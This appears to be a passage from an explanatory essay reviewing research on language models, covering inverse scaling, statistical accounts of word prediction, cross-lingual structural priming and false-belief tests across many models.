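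Neither study shows how a current chatbot would answer if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo date from 2024. Michaelov and colleagues also chose versions without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because they wanted to know whether models use world knowledge when predicting, not whether they can answer questions about it.

### Getting worse with more training

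Relatedness is one of several cues that can increasingly mislead a model as it learns. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) asked in *Emergent Inabilities?* whether a single model can get worse at a task as its training continues. They tested eight Pythia models at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), on twelve multiple-choice tasks.

The largest model, Pythia 12B, got worse on eight of the twelve. The evidence is clear for five, where larger models also declined more steeply:

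- **Two versions of TruthfulQA** test whether a model prefers facts to popular misconceptions, for example rest and fluids over antibiotics for a viral infection.
- **Memo Trap** asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".
- **Pattern Match Suppression** asks the model to break a repeating pattern.
- **Hindsight Neglect** asks whether a bet was worth taking when a good bet lost or a bad one won.

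For the other three tasks, Michaelov and Bergen claim only possible evidence, because the decline appeared in just the largest one or two models. One of these tasks is to repeat a text exactly, including its mistakes. Pythia 12B was among the best models at this before its score fell relatively suddenly.

In several of these tasks, the right answer conflicts with something common in the training text, like the familiar ending of a proverb. The better a model learns the proverb, the less likely it is to give a different ending. This is a problem for the view that better prediction generally indicates better understanding. But Michaelov and Bergen chose the tasks because researchers already knew that larger models did worse on them, so the result of eight out of twelve doesn't show how common such declines are.

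Michaelov told Communications of the ACM that models repeat what they have been exposed to. He was discussing one kind of failure on TruthfulQA, a test designed to provoke it, and was not judging language models in general.

The same article reports that some inverse scaling reverses in large enough models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Ameya Prabhu, who helped organise a competition to find examples of inverse scaling, told the magazine that this had happened on only some tasks. The Pythia models are also small by current standards and were not trained to follow instructions, which several of these tasks require. Their scores are better evidence of what prediction training alone does than of what current systems can do.

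### How much simple statistics explain

The 2025 study of training, which found that three simple measures explain up to 98% of the variance in models' word probabilities, might seem to settle what prediction training does. Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, versions of GPT-2, and small models of two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV. Counting every training snapshot, this made 1,418 model instances. For each instance they fitted an equation of this form:

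log P(model) ≈ a + b₁ · log P(word) + b₂ · log P(word | previous four words) + b₃ · similarity

The first probability on the right is how common the word is in a large collection of text. The second is how often the word follows the four words before it. Similarity is how close the word's vector is to the average of the vectors for its context. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how strongly the model's predictions follow each measure.

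All the models went through the same phases. First they came to favour common words, whatever the context. Then the weight on frequency fell and the weight on the previous four words rose, before both stabilised. The equation fits best at the end of the first phase, when a model has learned little more than which words are common. At that point it explains between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. That share then drops sharply and levels off, but stays above about half even in the largest models.

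The fit falls most in the largest Pythia models, while they are beginning to outperform smaller models on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions by then reflect more complex cues. The 98% figure therefore describes models early in training, before they can do many tasks well.

Even the lower figure doesn't show that half of a model's prediction comes from simple statistics. Common words are more likely to come next, and words in a coherent text usually relate to what came before. So anyone who fully understood a text and predicted it well would also produce probabilities that correlate with all three measures. The researchers say there is no direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role in the predictions. The findings about brakes and medication are more useful because they come from cases where relatedness favors a wrong answer.

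### Grammar across languages

Michaelov also has evidence from structural priming that models learn something more abstract than which words go together. Structural priming is people's tendency to process and reuse a sentence structure more readily when they have just encountered it. For instance, after "the cook showed a hat to the boxer", a speaker is more likely to say "gave a book to the student" than "gave the student a book". Within one language, repeated words such as "to" might cause this. Shared words are a much less likely explanation if a Dutch sentence has the same effect on an English one.

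In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) compared multilingual models with human results from eight experiments across six languages and four experiments within single languages other than English. They found evidence of abstract grammatical representations in the models that work similarly to people's and can affect the text a model produces in another language.

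A later study found limits to this sharing. In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), including Michaelov, trained small models on two languages and controlled how much of each the models received and when. Priming still occurred across languages, but it was stronger in some directions than in others and less reliable between less similar languages.

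The priming results count against the idea that models only track words and their neighbours. But they don't show that models grasp meaning, because they concern grammar, which Bender and Koller treat as part of form.

A study of Italian tests something closer to meaning. Italian speakers often leave out "he" or "she", and listeners have to work out who is meant. In a 2022 paper on these omitted pronouns, Michaelov and Bergen tested 12 models on sentences from five experiments. Three versions of XGLM, with 2.9, 4.5 and 7.5 billion parameters, showed the human pattern in all five, and others showed it in some. Michaelov and Bergen conclude that people's expectations about who is meant could come from exposure to language. The result also shows that models can pick up cues about which person a sentence concerns by learning to predict words, though preferring one person over another is much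 less than having a situation model of what that person is doing.

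## Whether text alone can teach reasoning about beliefs

A reader with a situation model of a story has to keep track of what each character believes, which may differ from what is true. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s with the false belief task, in which someone works out what a character wrongly believes, usually about where an object is. Michaelov is fourth author on two studies that give this task to language models, so their conclusions are not his alone.

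### A book, a box and a basket

In one of the stories, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna then comes in and moves the book to the basket. In the false-belief version, she does this while Sean is in the kitchen, so he should still expect to find the book in the box. In the true-belief version, he watches her do it before he leaves. In both versions, Sean then comes back to read, and the text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the".

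Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave such stories to people, who typed in the missing word, and to a version of GPT-3. For the model they compared the probabilities of the two locations:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

The log odds are the surprisal of "basket" minus the surprisal of "box". They are positive when the model gives "box" a higher probability than "basket", and negative when the reverse is true. If the model gives "box" a probability of 40% and "basket" 10%, the log odds are 2 bits. A model that takes account of what Sean saw should have lower log odds when he watched the move than when he didn't.

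The team wrote 192 passages, made up of 16 versions of each of 12 stories. The versions varied in which location came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence described a belief or an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Every passage mentioned each location twice, so a model could not succeed just by naming the most recent or most frequent one. The stories were new, so they could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

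GPT-3's log odds fell when the character had seen the move. The model favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, while people were right 82.7% of the time.

Human accuracy depends on which participants are included. The team recruited 1,156 people and kept 613, excluding most of the others for wrongly answering a question about where the object really was. Among everyone who answered with one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. But the team had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention. So 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers.

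The first study's best result came from a version of GPT-3 that was trained to follow instructions as well as to predict text. When the models had to produce the missing word themselves, this version scored 73.4%, while the original GPT-3, without the extra training, scored only 60.4%.

### The test with 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same 192 passages through 41 publicly downloadable models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They compared the results with the human answers from the first study.

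In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds reliably depended on what the character knew, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, both with and without instruction training. Prediction training alone can therefore reach this level, which removes the complication with GPT-3.

Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a reliable difference. The trend with size was uneven, though. OLMo 2 13B beat the 32B version, and in a separate test of larger models, including several with about 70 billion parameters, the best scored 73.4%.

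### Whether the models account for people's answers

Accuracy can't show whether language statistics would be enough to explain what people do. Both studies therefore tested whether a model's log odds could predict individual people's answers. For the story about Sean, the equation is:

log odds that a person answers "box" = a + b₁ · model's log odds + b₂ · wording + b₃ · first mention + b₄ · last mention + b₅ · saw the move

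The researchers first fitted the equation without the last term, so it included the model's predictions, the wording of the final sentence and the order of the locations, but no direct information about whether Sean saw the move. Then they added that term and fitted the equation again. If the model's predictions already captured everything about Sean's knowledge that affects people's answers, the new term would explain almost nothing more.

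They measured the improvement as twice the difference between the two fits' log likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability the fitted equation assigns to people's actual answers. With one added term, a value above about 3.8 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The value was 30.4 for GPT-3 and ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 for the 41 models, but these results aren't directly comparable because the second analysis allowed for fewer differences between stories. None of the models fully accounted for the effect on people.

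In 2022, Trott and colleagues concluded that language statistics can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs, but that people also rely on something else, perhaps an innate capacity or social experience. They limited this conclusion to language statistics as GPT-3 reflects them. The limit matters because a model may fall short either when text doesn't contain enough information or when the model hasn't learned all that the text could teach. If a model always tracked what Sean saw, its log odds would nearly duplicate the added term, so it would probably pass the test however it did the tracking.

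Even if a language model passed the test, that wouldn't show that children could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

### "Thinks" and "looks in"

People and models are both more likely to choose the object's original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after a sentence about where John looks. In the 2026 study, this bias in people was at the 49th percentile of the models, so about half the models showed a stronger bias. But the effect of what the character saw was larger in people than in any of the models.

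Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" is a cue that a belief may be false. A speaker who knew that the book was in the basket, and that John knew it too, would normally say "John knows". A language model could learn this association from text because "thinks" often appears with uncertain or false beliefs. They suggest that the main task may be harder to learn from text because it may require a situation model, but they did not test for one in people or language models.

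The reasoning is the same as in the peanut study, where language statistics were enough to produce the human effect. Here they are enough to produce one effect but not the other. This makes the method more convincing, because its results can evidently count against an explanation based on language statistics as well as for one.

The bias also makes overall accuracy misleading. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on the same passages and found that larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table shows the percentage of passages that four sizes of OLMo 2 got right at the end of their main training.

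| Did the character see the move? | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| No | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Yes | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

The 13B model appears to handle false beliefs very well after "thinks", but it also picks the old location about four times in five when the character has watched the object being moved and so has a true belief. People also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference is much smaller.

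Kouwenhoven and colleagues then measured how the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B differed between the two wordings. Adding this difference to the model's activity on "goes to get" sentences improved its answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. Some of what looks like reasoning about beliefs is therefore a response to the word "thinks", though they say the model could also be genuinely reasoning. This bias can't explain the 14 sensitive models in the 2026 study, because both wordings appear equally often whether or not the character saw the move.

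### What passing the task would mean

In their 2022 discussion, Trott and colleagues consider whether success shows that a model can attribute beliefs, an ability psychologists often group under "theory of mind". They describe three positions and endorse none.

They call the first the "duck test". Researchers have taken success on false belief tasks as evidence that infants and apes represent what others believe, so a language model's success should count as the same kind of evidence. GPT-3 would then have a weaker form of the human ability.

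"Axiomatic rejection" holds that a system without a body or a social life can't attribute beliefs, and that no behavioural experiment could show otherwise. Trott and colleagues cite Bender and Koller among its sources. On this view, GPT-3's success shows that the false belief task is flawed, which also casts doubt on using the task to test people.

The remaining position, "differential construct validity", holds that the same task can measure reasoning about beliefs in people and something else in models. The psychologist Tomer Ullman takes roughly this view. The position depends on whether people and models reach their answers by different processes, and researchers would have to look inside the models to study this.

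Trott and colleagues favour a way of gathering better evidence that they take from the philosopher Marta Halina's work on animals. An animal might learn separately how to respond to closed eyes, a barrier or a turned head, but if it treats all of them as cases of not seeing, that is better evidence that it understands seeing. Similarly, Trott and colleagues think that if models succeeded across many different kinds of story, it would make sense to say the models attribute beliefs, provided we would say so of people who gave the same answers.

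Older models did badly by this standard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman altered the story to make the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to take this into account.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration, in case newer models had seen Ullman's. GPT-5, Claude and other models trained to work through problems step by step solved most of them. They still had trouble with transparent containers, and all of them failed when the object was on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Since the flower is in plain view, the expected answer is that Adu will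 see it on the suitcase. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

de Haan and colleagues argue that such stories are hard for models because they require picturing the scene, and that earlier failures showed unreliable reasoning rather than a missing ability. But Claude's answer also looks like what a system would produce if it had recognised a familiar test and given the usual solution. It is a pity that they didn't try these stories on people, some of whom might also say that Adu would first look where he left the flower.

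### The strongest current models

Another objection, that next-word probabilities understate what a model can do when someone asks it a question, is weak for instruction-trained models like the 21 tested in the 2026 study. Asking them "Where does David think the wine is?" raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62% but didn't improve the best models. Hu and Levy (2023) had found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that models' answers to questions about language were generally worse than the judgements implied by their probabilities.

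The evidence is stronger for current systems, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 all got full marks on standard false-belief stories. Claude did so even with its step-by-step mode turned off, but it needed that mode to do well on altered versions of the stories.

Results on harder tests are more mixed. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, but its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

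In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two copies of a model, each assigned a profession, try to choose the same word without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models on beliefs about beliefs. A fourth-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four were together when they saw the cake move, that single event gives the answer, so the researchers wrote stories in which each layer of belief depended on a different event. GPT-6 Sol got 92% of the simplest questions right and 32.5% of the fourth-order ones. The average for four leading models fell from 73.5%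 to 20%. People got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but they weren't allowed to reread the stories.

These results make it hard to argue that machines can't match people at simple false-belief stories. They are much weaker evidence that language statistics alone can teach this ability, because developers also train current systems on instructions, human feedback and problems with checkable answers, and rarely disclose the details. Trott and colleagues left out the closed models for this reason. Also, none of the studies of newer systems tested whether a model's predictions account for individual people's answers.

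The 2026 finding that people have something the models lack therefore applies only to the models tested, and a better learner trained on text alone might still overturn it. The finding that prediction can teach some sensitivity to what characters know is more secure. It would be stronger if models could acquire that sensitivity without reading stories like Sean's. The 192 passages do not appear in OLMo 2's training data, but they closely resemble well-known versions of the task. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training models on text that excludes the standard false-belief stories.
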